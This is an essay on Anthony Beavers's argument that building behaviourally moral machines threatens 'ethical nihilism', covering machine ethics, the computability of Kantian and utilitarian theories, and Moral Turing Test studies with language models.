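# Anthony Beavers on Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism

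## Beavers's question and the machine ethics it came from

*Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* is a twelve-page chapter by the philosopher Anthony F. Beavers in *Robot Ethics*, an MIT Press collection edited by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey. It belongs to the literature on machine ethics, the project of building machines whose own decisions meet moral standards. Most contributors ask whether the project can succeed and how engineers should pursue it, while Beavers asks how its success would affect morality. A robot that always behaves well may have no conscience or sense of duty, and may never have chosen to be good. If we call it moral anyway, we concede that a moral agent does not need these things, and it becomes hard to say why people should need them. Beavers calls this prospect ethical nihilism. He means that acts would still be right or wrong but the inner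 side of moral life would no longer count as part of morality, whereas the phrase usually suggests that nothing is really right or wrong.

Beavers is an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Evansville in Indiana and was the founding director of its cognitive science programme, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's profile *Anthony Beavers*. Around 2010 he succeeded Luciano Floridi as president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). He had been working towards the chapter since at least March 2009, when he spoke to the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics in Cincinnati on whether Kantian moral agency is desirable in a robot. In July 2011, with the chapter still forthcoming, he summarised its argument in his presidential address at Aarhus. The abstract of that address is in IACAP's *The Computational Turn* (2011). The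 Wellcome Collection's catalogue dates the book containing the chapter to 2012.

In the Cincinnati talk, Beavers built on the principle, commonly credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beavers added that "ought" also implies "might not". An angel that could only do right would have no duties, since it would be pointless to tell it what it ought to do. So anyone who wanted a robot with real duties, one we could fairly praise or blame, would have to make it capable of doing wrong, and Beavers thought it would be immoral to build such a robot. In a related draft, *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, he concluded that a simulation of moral behaviour is all we can decently want from robots, and asked why, if that is good enough for them, we should want something different for human beings. He uses the question there to argue against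 Kant, whom he accuses of importing a religious picture of humans as fallen creatures, whereas in the chapter he raises it as a worry about human beings.

### What machine ethics was trying to do

In 2005 driverless vehicles crossed 132 miles of desert in a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Army was developing armed robotic vehicles. Such machines would sometimes have to act without a human operator, and a number of philosophers and computer scientists concluded that they needed built-in moral checks. They also had a philosophical motive. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who did much to establish machine ethics, held that ethics must become computable if we are to know exactly how an agent should behave in a dilemma. They liked to cite Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest". Beavers opened his IACAP address with the Andersons'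 claim and then asked, "But at what cost?"

The field's standard vocabulary came from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences. Moor's example was the robot jockey that camel owners in Qatar had begun to use in place of young boys, many of them slaves. An *implicit ethical agent* does no moral reasoning, but its designers have built good behaviour into it. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and an autopilot that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and works out from them what to do. An early attempt was the Andersons' program MedEthEx, which dealt with patients who refused treatment. It weighed the patient's autonomy against the likely harm and benefit, then advised the health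 worker either to accept the refusal or to try again to persuade the patient. A *full ethical agent*, such as an ordinary adult human, can make and justify moral judgements and also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

Beavers is concerned with the gap between explicit and full agents. Moor described explicit agents as acting from ethics and not merely according to it, which echoes Kant's contrast between acting from duty and merely conforming to it. But Kant's contrast concerns motive, whereas Moor's concerns how the agent reaches its decision. For Kant, a shopkeeper who gives honest change because honesty is good for trade has done nothing of moral worth. A program can satisfy Moor's description without having any motive, so the Kantian phrase has already lost part of its original meaning.

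In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a Moral Turing Test for judging whether a machine had succeeded. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator converses in writing with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The Moral Turing Test restricts the conversation to morality. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this favours agents who are good at giving reasons, although on some moral theories actions are what matter. They therefore considered a variant in which the judge reads paired descriptions of things a human and a machine actually did, without any detail that would identify the machine. But a machine that behaved better than people would be easy to spot and would therefore fail, so they considered asking the judge which agent had acted less morally. The machine then passes if judges do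 not pick it more often than the human. In every version the judge has only answers or conduct to go on, so the test gives no weight to whether the agent cared.

### Beavers reads *Moral Machines*

Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach later wrote *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, the book that introduced the field to a wider public. Beavers reviewed it for the magazine Philosophy Now in early 2009 and agreed that the subject was urgent. Automated systems already regulated the American power grid, monitored financial transactions and made medical diagnoses, and Wallach and Allen predicted that within a few years a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe.

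Their book sorts designs by where the morality comes from. In a top-down design, the engineer starts with a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, Kant's ethics or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, works out what computing its verdicts would require, and writes the algorithms. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards, either by learning from experience, somewhat as a child does, or through a genetic algorithm, which breeds generations of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do best. Wallach and Allen doubted that either would work alone. A top-down machine has to settle which of countless facts and consequences bear on its decision, a form of what AI researchers call the frame problem, and a machine that learns may learn the wrong lesson. They recommended a hybrid modeled on virtue ethics, which suits the purpose because people can describe a virtue such as honesty in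 general terms but have to acquire it by practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* still divides machine ethics into bottom-up, top-down and mixed approaches.

The important passage for Beavers's later argument is in the book's fourth chapter. Wallach and Allen grant that full moral agency, as philosophers usually understand it, requires consciousness, understanding and free will, and that machines have none of these and are unlikely to get them soon. They think the design of artificial moral agents (AMAs) can go ahead anyway. AMAs are manufactured agents that act morally whether or not anyone can hold them responsible. For that practical purpose, they write, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter". They add that human consciousness and understanding evolved as solutions to particular problems, and that there may be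 other solutions.

Beavers paraphrased the passage as saying that there may be more than one way to be a moral agent. The paraphrase fits the remark about evolution reasonably well, but it is much stronger than the remark about design, which an engineer can sensibly accept without committing to a theory of morality. An engineer who has to certify a hospital robot will look at what the robot does, and can do so while believing that it is not a moral agent at all. Allen himself defended the narrow reading. In the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he explained that he and Wallach had wanted to know how to improve machines that people were already building, without prejudging what morality is or who has it. He thought practical ethics could proceed without an answer, since utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is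 bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen called the prospect of machines that follow moral principles remote, and the prospect of machines that understand them even more remote.

Wallach and Allen did not quite expect the practical claim to stay practical. The epilogue to their book, *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics* (2009), discusses how trying to design moral agents changes our understanding of ourselves, and they expected it to show how rich human moral decision-making is. Beavers agreed in 2009. He ended his review by praising what such work reveals about human morality, and he called the Moral Turing Test "provocative" without any sign of alarm. Two years later he still believed that the work would change how people understand themselves, but he feared that they would come to describe themselves in terms that fit the machine.

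### What happened to "thinking"

Beavers's chapter *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* begins with a precedent from Turing, who predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Beavers reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought in 1990 that this had come true, although no machine had yet passed Turing's test. According to Beavers, the meaning of "thinking" had changed, as research in AI and cognitive science encouraged people to regard it as a kind of computation that both computers and humans can do. He finds earlier signs of the change in the mechanistic philosophy of the early modern period, and perhaps glimmers among the Greeks. Over time, he believes, "thinking" became separated from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom.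 We now call cars and phones smart, for example, but Beavers does not consider his smart phone wise. The older categories seem to him to be "bygones" that now have little place in scientific conceptions of thought.

If this could happen to "thinking", it could happen to "moral". In the IACAP address, Beavers asked whether the effort to make ethics computable would lead us to redefine "moral" to fit machines, and so change its meaning for humans as well.

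The precedent is less secure than it looks. Sandis and Harper (2021), in *The AI of the Beholder*, point out that Turing was predicting how people would talk, and that he expected the meaning of "thinking" to change too. A change in a word's meaning leaves open what became of the thing the word used to stand for. Beavers's own example counts against him, because his readers see at once that a phone can be smart without being wise, and they could not see this if they had lost the idea of wisdom. Researchers have kept the older categories too. Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin studied the psychology of wisdom from the 1980s onwards, and insight is a standard topic in research on problem-solving. "Thinking" seems to have gained a less demanding sense without losing its richer one.

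"Computer" was once a job title, and the job disappeared as the word came to refer to machines. But human computers lost their work because the machines calculated faster, and they would have lost it whatever the machines were called. To show that conscience could disappear in the same way, Beavers would need a similar cause, some reason why people would stop having or using it, and a change of vocabulary does not obviously provide one.

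Still, morality may be more exposed to changes of vocabulary than thinking is. People go on reasoning and having insights whatever they call it, but holding someone to account depends partly on concepts. To blame or forgive people, one has to regard them as guilty, or as having broken a promise. A society that had really stopped using those concepts would have stopped holding people to account. So the loss that Beavers fears is possible, and the history of "thinking" is a poor guide to how likely it is. How people treat machines in earnest would be a better guide. In *Can machines be people*, another chapter of *Robot Ethics*, Sparrow proposes testing claims about the moral standing of machines by considering what it would involve to assert them seriously in familiar, everyday situations. The same test suits the word "moral". It is easy to write "moral machine" in a grant application, but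 as long as people find it absurd to resent a machine's betrayal or accept its apology, the word still has its old meaning.

### The argument in outline

Beavers therefore needs a reason, not just a precedent, for letting a description that fits machines govern what we say about people. The main part of his argument is meant to provide that reason. His summary in the IACAP address, which builds on the Cincinnati talk, can be divided into five steps.

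1. "Ought" implies "might not". We can hold an agent responsible, and praise or blame it, only if it is able to act wrongly.
2. It would be wrong to build machines that are able to act immorally. The machines we may build are therefore ones that behave morally and cannot do otherwise.
3. "Ought" also implies implementability. If a human or a machine can act morally, it is because some mechanism, in "software or wetware", has the components for it, and so a moral theory is viable only if real, working agents can carry it out.
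4. To call the machines of step 2 moral, we have to redefine the word. Full moral agency, with its interiority (conscience, intention, a sense of duty and guilt), becomes enough for being moral but is no longer required. This is the sufficiency argument.
5. What morality does not require of machines it does not require of anyone. Conscience, the felt weight of responsibility and moral accountability become inessential to ethics, which turns into a matter of outward behaviour. This is ethical nihilism, the doctrine that "morality needs no internal sanctions", where an internal sanction is a psychological force that restrains our desires and makes us care whether we are good. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sums up what Beavers thinks would be left in place of conscience and duty: an agent's position in a chain of causes.

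## Can the major moral theories be carried out by a machine?

In step 3, Beavers holds that "ought" implies implementability. He makes the case in *Is Ethics Headed for Moral Behaviorism and Should We Care?*, a 2012 essay in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, where he presents the principle as an extension of "ought implies can." He argues that whatever a theory recommends must lie within the power of some agent, and that every agent we know of is a physical thing. A theory can fail this test for logical or empirical reasons. Beavers admits that the principle looks odd at first. He thinks that Kant's ethics and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, two of the best-known theories in ethics, fail it because both run into a moral version of the frame problem.

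### The frame problem in ethics

The name "frame problem" dates from 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic and found that they had to state everything an action leaves unchanged as well as everything it changes. Philosophers now use it for the wider problem of telling which facts matter to a decision, which troubled Wallach and Allen. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the battery out on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that checks the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, programmed to ignore irrelevant side effects, does nothing except list the thousands it has decided to ignore.

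In ethics, the difficulty begins before any theory is applied. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* considers an operator who wants a robot to do something unethical and so has good reason to deceive it. A robot that reasons perfectly from false information will still do wrong. The robot therefore needs to solve the frame problem in moral matters and infer what the people around it believe and intend.

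Kant's theory has a further difficulty, because its verdict on an act can depend on how specifically the act is described. Under his test, an act is permissible only if everyone in the same situation could act on the same maxim, which is the rule the person is acting on. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. Suppose his maxim is "When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay it". If everyone did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody could borrow by making them, so the maxim defeats itself and the act is forbidden. If his maxim is instead "When I need money for my child's emergency operation, I will falsely promise to repay it", the verdict depends on a guess about how lenders would react. They might come to distrust the parents of sick children, or such cases might be so rare that they would go on lending. If the maxim includes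 the man's fingerprints, the lender's name and today's date, then as a universal law it would permit exactly one false promise. Lending would survive that, so the act would be permissible.

Beavers objects that any maxim will universalise if it covers only people exactly like the agent in exactly the agent's situation, so any act could be permissible. A machine would need a non-arbitrary way to decide how broad the maxim should be, and he doubts that anyone can provide one without first assuming which acts are wrong.

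Kantians such as Onora O'Neill answer this by starting from a definition that Beavers himself quotes, in which a maxim is the "subjective principle of acting". On this view, the breadth of a maxim is a fact about the agent. The borrower would have told the same lie to another lender the next day, so the name and the date are not part of his maxim. This is a reasonable answer for human beings, although people often misdescribe their own reasons. It is less useful to an engineer, because a machine without reasons of its own has only the maxim that somebody wrote for it. Kant's test may need an agent with an inner life, which researchers in machine ethics hoped to do without.

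Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Kantian machines are not feasible. Even if they are right, that would not make Kant's theory untenable by Beavers's standard or give people a reason to abandon it, because the theory could still run in human brains.

Mill's principle is that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, and he means the happiness of everyone they affect. This is hard to compute because each consequence leads to others. Suppose, for example, that an act can turn out in three ways, that each of these can lead to three further developments, and so on. After ten steps there are 59,049 possible histories, and after twenty there are almost 3.5 billion. The theory has no rule for where to stop counting. Beavers points out that an atrocity might, over a long enough period, turn out to maximise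 happiness, while a kind gesture might end in tragedy. He concludes that the principle is computationally intractable. He allows that some modified, tractable form of utilitarianism might survive, but he is more pessimistic about Kant's theory.

Mill answered a version of this complaint from some of his critics, who said that there was no time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. He replied that humanity had had its whole past to learn how actions tend to turn out, and he compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea with the calculations already done.

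Beavers treats utilitarianism and Kantian ethics as having the same problem, but they fail in different ways. A utilitarian machine would reach a verdict if it had enough knowledge and time. A Kantian machine with no rule for drawing maxims would not reach one however fast it ran, because its task is incompletely specified.

### How hard the calculations are

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps, and so the time, needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and intractable if it grows faster, for instance by doubling with every item added. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applied this distinction to the main moral theories.

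Beavers began by giving the utilitarian machine an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any act would be. Choosing the best single act is then simple, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of options. But people usually do several things, and the value of a combination need not be the sum of its parts. With four possible acts, the machine must check 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. The same formulas give over a billion combinations for thirty acts, and nearly ten million ordered plans for only ten.

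A real machine has no oracle, so it has to estimate what will happen. Many utilitarians ask agents to maximise expected happiness, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. That is a fairer demand, but Stenseke points to results showing that calculating such probabilities is intractable in general, and so is approximating them. Some decisions about a changing world are also intractable. He describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. In its general form, the problem of deciding whom to watch to minimise mischief is intractable even to approximate.

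Deontological rules seem to require much less computation. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which the time needed to check a plan against such rules grew only in proportion to the plan's length, whereas the utilitarian check was intractable. He thinks much of this advantage is illusory. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" is quick to apply only if the machine can recognise X reliably and Y is right in every instance of X, so someone must already have done the difficult work. He makes a similar point about a version of the Golden Rule that respects other people's preferences. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people, it requires 80 billion checks, which a modern processor could complete in about a minute. But the checks also require information about how each act affects each person, which the machine could not easily obtain.

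Stenseke firmly concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he warns against treating tractability as a strict boundary between what can and cannot be done. Small problems stay easy, and for many problems that are hard in general, there are good methods for the cases people actually meet. He advises designers to aim for the best that limited resources allow. His results show that no machine can follow Mill's principle perfectly, but they leave room for machines that follow it fairly well.

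### A standard or a method?

Beavers needs to say whether following a theory fairly well counts as implementing it. If only perfection counts, the premise rules out far too much. No person or computer can add numbers of unlimited length, yet nobody thinks the rules of addition are untenable. Beavers himself treats honesty as necessary for the other virtues, because without it people deceive themselves. He also says that self-deception is very hard to avoid, but he still counts honesty as a virtue. If partial success counts, both theories can be implemented. People sometimes refuse to make promises they could not want everyone to make, and health services choose vaccination programmes by their expected benefits.

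Kant's principle does not support the stricter reading either. "Ought implies can" concerns whether an agent is able to perform an act, while implementability concerns whether it can work out which act to perform. Someone who has no way to discover a lock's combination is still able to turn the dial to the right numbers. Philosophers dispute whether such a person "can" open the lock, and Beavers's extension of Kant works only if the person cannot.

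R. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that utilitarianism could correctly explain what makes acts right even if it gave people no usable method for identifying right acts. Peter Railton added in 1984 that someone committed to the best outcomes will often do better by acting from affection or habit than by calculating. Utilitarians can therefore treat the principle of utility as a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. A machine that only followed simple rules could still be a good utilitarian machine, provided those rules produced better results than the alternatives.

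Stenseke is not wholly satisfied with this. He proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that limits on computation constrain moral behaviour and thinking. As a standard for theories, it requires that people following a theory that offers guidance have the resources to solve the problems it poses. This is close to Beavers's premise but milder, because it applies only so far as a theory is meant to guide action, and a theory that fails it needs revision. Stenseke hopes that it would exclude "self-effacing" theories, whose aims an agent achieves better by not following them. Act utilitarianism is the standard example. Derek Parfit, who discussed such theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), did not think that being self-effacing made a theory false.

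Beavers's remark about atrocities is harder for utilitarians to answer. To choose good rules of thumb, we need to know roughly which rules lead to good results. If the distant effects of an act can outweigh the near ones, a record of good near effects is weak evidence that a rule is good. Utilitarians usually reply that effects nobody can foresee give no reason to prefer one option to another, so they can be ignored. That works if the unforeseeable effects are equally likely to favour either option, which is hard to establish for large decisions. The problem is serious, but it concerns what anyone can know about the future, so a faster computer would not help.

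The philosopher Thomas Powers tried something similar with Kant's ethics. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) he suggested that a machine could sort acts into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency. But the maxim "I will make a false promise" contains no contradiction by itself. One appears only when the machine is also given background facts, such as that promises work only if people believe them. Powers therefore considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but somebody has to decide which ones to add, and this brings back the frame problem. According to Beavers, by 2006 Powers was treating the categorical imperative as a heuristic for behaviour rather than a strict rule.

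Beavers calls this a worthy attempt but asks, if the imperative is a heuristic, "what is the algorithm for which it provides the short cut?" A heuristic does not strictly need an algorithm behind it. "Don't drive when tired" is a good rule of thumb for avoiding accidents, although no algorithm guarantees that result. But a heuristic does need a goal to be judged against, and here Beavers has found a real weakness. A utilitarian can judge rules of thumb by whether they increase happiness. Kant offered the categorical imperative as the standard itself, so anyone who turns it into a rule of thumb has to find another standard for it to serve. Powers's machine may be workable, but it is unclear what makes it Kantian.

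### Machines that learn instead

According to an online summary of *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers expected that designers, unable to program Kant's or Mill's theory directly, would turn to hybrid and virtue-based designs of the kind Wallach and Allen recommended, which do not need a new calculation for every decision. He also expected them to care more about what a machine does than about its inner states. Powers, too, moved toward judging machines by their behaviour. White describes Powers's later position, "limited behaviorism", as the view that researchers should stop waiting for a complete theory, ask whether the machine's right acts are equivalent to a human's, and expect to muddle through as new parents do.

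A strict test of implementability would exclude these designs as well. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) notes that hybrids inherit problems from both of the approaches they combine, such as when to rely on a rule and when to calculate afresh. Learning has limits too, because the mathematical "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method does well on every possible task. A machine that learns virtue therefore depends on assumptions about what its examples have in common. Stenseke still favours a virtue-based approach, but he does not expect virtue ethics to specify in advance which dispositions a machine needs. He would start from a particular practice, such as care of the elderly, and ask which ones would let the machine do that job well.

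Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have taken the learning approach much further. They learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, and their developers then train them to give the kinds of answers the developers prefer. Nobody has to write a complete moral theory into them. Stenseke cites a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model reproduced human moral judgements with near-perfect accuracy, and later work by the same group in which a model's advice seemed more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of expert ethicists. Language models can also handle much of the frame problem. A current model given Dennett's story will readily notice that moving the wagon moves the bomb, although the storyteller has already picked out the wagon and the bomb from everything else in the room.

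This weakens the link between whether a moral theory can be implemented and whether it is true. Language models can give sensible moral answers even though no one has produced the exact account of right conduct that the Andersons wanted. Stenseke notes that researchers still lack a rigorous explanation of why trained networks generalise as well as they do. If good moral behaviour does not require running a moral theory as a program, then the difficulty of programming Kant's or Mill's theory is poor evidence against either.

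Training still requires a moral standard. Developers have to decide which answers to reward, and Stenseke stresses that a learning system depends on a measure of success that someone else has chosen. The assumption that the internet is a fair sample of human values is already questionable, and he cites work suggesting that later training can suppress the bad behaviour learned from it without fully removing it. The standard used in training serves as Bales's criterion, and the trained network serves as the procedure. A developer could in principle reward answers for their expected effects on happiness, as a utilitarian would want. Kant's standard is harder to use because it concerns the principle behind an act, and the developer has to judge mostly from the model's output. Rewarding honest answers would not distinguish Kant's prudent shopkeeper from one who is honest out of duty.

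## Does moral agency require an inner life?

In his 2012 essay for the American Philosophical Association, Beavers set out the sufficiency argument, which addresses whether a machine trained to behave well without a conscience is a moral agent. The argument depends on three definitions. A moral agent is "any agent that does the right thing morally, however determined". A responsible moral agent (RMA) is a moral agent that is fully responsible and accountable for its actions. It decides for itself whether to act, so others can blame it when it fails. An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a manufactured moral agent, which may or may not be an RMA. Beavers worded the first definition to avoid assuming any theory of moral behaviour, because he wanted to leave open whether an AMA should also be an RMA.

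Beavers argues in two sentences that the inner life an agent needs in order to be an RMA is sufficient but not necessary for being a moral agent, and is therefore not essential to moral agency. With the unstated premises filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent is a moral agent if it does the right thing, whatever makes it do so.
2. Interiority can make an agent do the right thing, as when people keep a promise because they would feel guilty about breaking it.
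3. Something else, such as a well-designed program, can also make an agent do the right thing.
4. Interiority is therefore enough for moral agency but not required for it.
5. Since moral agency does not require interiority, interiority is not essential to it.

Beavers adds that there may be other and more effective ways to be a moral agent.

According to an online summary of *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents "evaporates". If doing the right thing is all that counts, a moral agent does not need the consciousness, intentions and free will that set full agents apart. By the same reasoning, Moor's cash machine is a moral agent too, since it pays out the right sum. Beavers can still describe the difference, using the term RMA for what Moor called a full agent, but an agent no longer has to be an RMA to be moral.

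Taken literally, the definitions cause a problem for Beavers. Macbeth has a conscience, and it torments him, but he murders Duncan anyway. Because he does not do the right thing, he is not a moral agent by the first definition, so interiority is not sufficient for moral agency. He cannot be an RMA either, because every RMA is a moral agent, yet he is exactly the kind of person we hold responsible. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by defining a moral agent as someone capable of acting rightly or wrongly. Beavers could repair his definition by saying that a moral agent is *able* to do the right thing. This change would have little effect on his argument, because his worry about nihilism depends on the claim that interiority is unnecessary.

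### The shopkeeper and the till

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. One shopkeeper might do this because cheating is wrong, and another because a reputation for cheating would ruin him. Suppose a third shop has only an automatic till, which takes each price from a fixed list and cannot charge more. Customers pay the same in all three shops, and by Beavers's definition the till is as much a moral agent as either shopkeeper, provided it is an agent at all.

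Kant would say that only the first shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth, but he would still regard the second as a moral agent, because that man could have acted from duty. Kant therefore agrees with Beavers that someone can do the right thing without the right motive. But he would deny that anything incapable of acting from duty, such as the till, is a moral agent.

The motives make a practical difference when circumstances change. If the prudent shopkeeper is about to retire, he no longer has a selfish reason to be honest with a tourist who will never return. The till still charges the listed price, so it is more reliable than he is. But if the owner enters £10 for a £1 loaf by mistake, the till will overcharge every customer who buys one. The dutiful shopkeeper would notice and give the money back. An engineer could add a check for implausible prices, and more checks as other failures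 appeared, and the example does not show that the till could never match the dutiful shopkeeper's record. A Kantian who still sees a difference has to say that a machine that acted rightly in every possible case would lack something morally important. Kant did believe this, holding that a good will would keep its full value even if it achieved nothing.

A Kantian therefore has no reason to accept the first premise, and anyone who does accept it has already conceded most of the argument. The phrase "however determined" is neutral about which acts are right, since utilitarians and Kantians can each supply their own list, but not about whether the cause of an act matters, which is the point in dispute. One could prove in the same way that musicians need not be able to hear, by defining a musician as anything that produces the right notes and citing a player piano as evidence. Beavers half admits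 the difficulty when he says that a moral agent without responsibility makes no sense on the conventional view of responsibility. He can stipulate a different meaning, as engineers often do, but then his conclusion holds only for that meaning. To apply it to people, he would need evidence that his definition fits what they mean, or are coming to mean, by "moral".

### What the Moral Turing Tests found

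Experiments with language models provide some evidence on this question. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic version of the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed. They used ten short descriptions of misconduct. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each description, they paired a human explanation of why the act was or was not wrong with one by OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose the best human explanations they could find among the answers of 68 philosophy undergraduates, but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

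The final sample was 286 American adults. In the first round, the participants did not know that a machine had written anything, and only seven guessed it. They compared the two explanations in each pair on ten qualities and preferred GPT-4's on seven. They agreed with it more and thought its author more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, as well as a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were often small. On virtue, for example, the average participant chose GPT-4 only about once more than the student in every ten comparisons. In the second round, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked the participants which one. The proportion of correct answers ranged from 58 to 82 per cent across the pairs, and four-fifths of the participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4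 thus passed the comparative version of the test, in which judges assess moral quality, but failed the version in which they try to identify the machine.

Style may explain part of the result. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters to the students' 324, and about 70 per cent of the participants mentioned length or word choice when asked how the two sources differed. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), also attributes the higher moral ratings to style. Undergraduates are also a modest standard of comparison. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, a study from the Wharton School's Mack Institute, compared an AI's advice with a human expert's, and online participants, MBA students and experts all rated the two about equally useful on average. To limit the effect of style, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated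 ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's writing before comparing its advice with his on twenty dilemmas from his New York Times column.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also asked how people's beliefs about authorship relate to their moral agreement. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which were several generations old by the time the study appeared. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. A further 230 people then judged a selection of the answers and were paid a small amount for each correct guess about the source. They were right 64 per cent of the time for the older model and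 71 per cent for the newer. For a third set of answers, the researchers had a model shorten the older model's text and add spelling mistakes. Accuracy on the personal dilemmas then fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance.

In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. Yet across the study they tended to agree less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may find a machine's moral judgements persuasive while refusing to regard it as a moral agent. If so, people are resisting the change of meaning that Beavers predicted. But the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so some participants may have decided that an answer came from a machine because they disliked it. The researchers also did not ask participants directly whether a machine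 can be a moral agent.

The results are weaker evidence about moral agency than they might seem. When Aharoni's participants judged GPT-4 to be the better person, nearly all of them thought they were reading a human being, so they were inferring a person's character from a few sentences rather than crediting a machine with virtue. Later in the survey they thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, averaging 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.52 when asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share. Perhaps they did not think responsibility required consciousness, although some of them may have been thinking of the companies that make the systems.

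More importantly, these tests examined what the models wrote about other people's conduct. Beavers defines a moral agent by what it does, and an agent can explain why robbery is wrong and still rob someone. So even a perfect score would not show that a model meets his definition. The models' judgements may also be unstable. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral questions could change when the researchers merely relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

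### Can any test measure whether a machine is ethical?

In *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark combines a set of problems with a way of scoring the answers, so its designers need to know which answers are correct. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas as the problems, but philosophers devised dilemmas to bring out disagreements between theories. In the trolley cases, a utilitarian would both divert the trolley and push the man off the bridge, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push him, because that uses him as a mere means. A designer who marks one answer as correct takes a side in this disagreement. LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarking ethics presupposes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, which AI researchers rarely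 defend. They would prefer researchers to speak of "values", since researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

This is a good reason not to score machines on dilemmas. It is less convincing for the gunpoint robbery, because every major theory condemns it, so a machine that approved of it would have failed a reasonable test. The objection also does not support the view that moral agency needs an inner life. If nobody knows the right answer to the bridge case, looking inside the machine for a conscience will not reveal it. LaCroix and Luccioni challenge Beavers's assumption that we can tell when an agent "does the right thing", and their challenge applies as much to judging people as to judging machines.

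### Agency without consciousness

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already separated moral agency from the mind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. One of their examples is the search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives but treats the search as a game. They call the dog a moral agent but do not hold it morally responsible. Their definition improves on Beavers's by including wrongdoers such as Macbeth and excluding the till, which cannot adapt. But a Kantian would object to it just as strongly, since the dog's motives have no bearing on whether it qualifies.

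Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls such accounts highly revisionary and tries to show that machines could meet the traditional, stricter standard. The paper imagines philosophers who are helping to build a robot that is a moral agent but cannot make it conscious. Consciousness here means felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. Semler argues that the robot could still have the capacities that moral agency requires.

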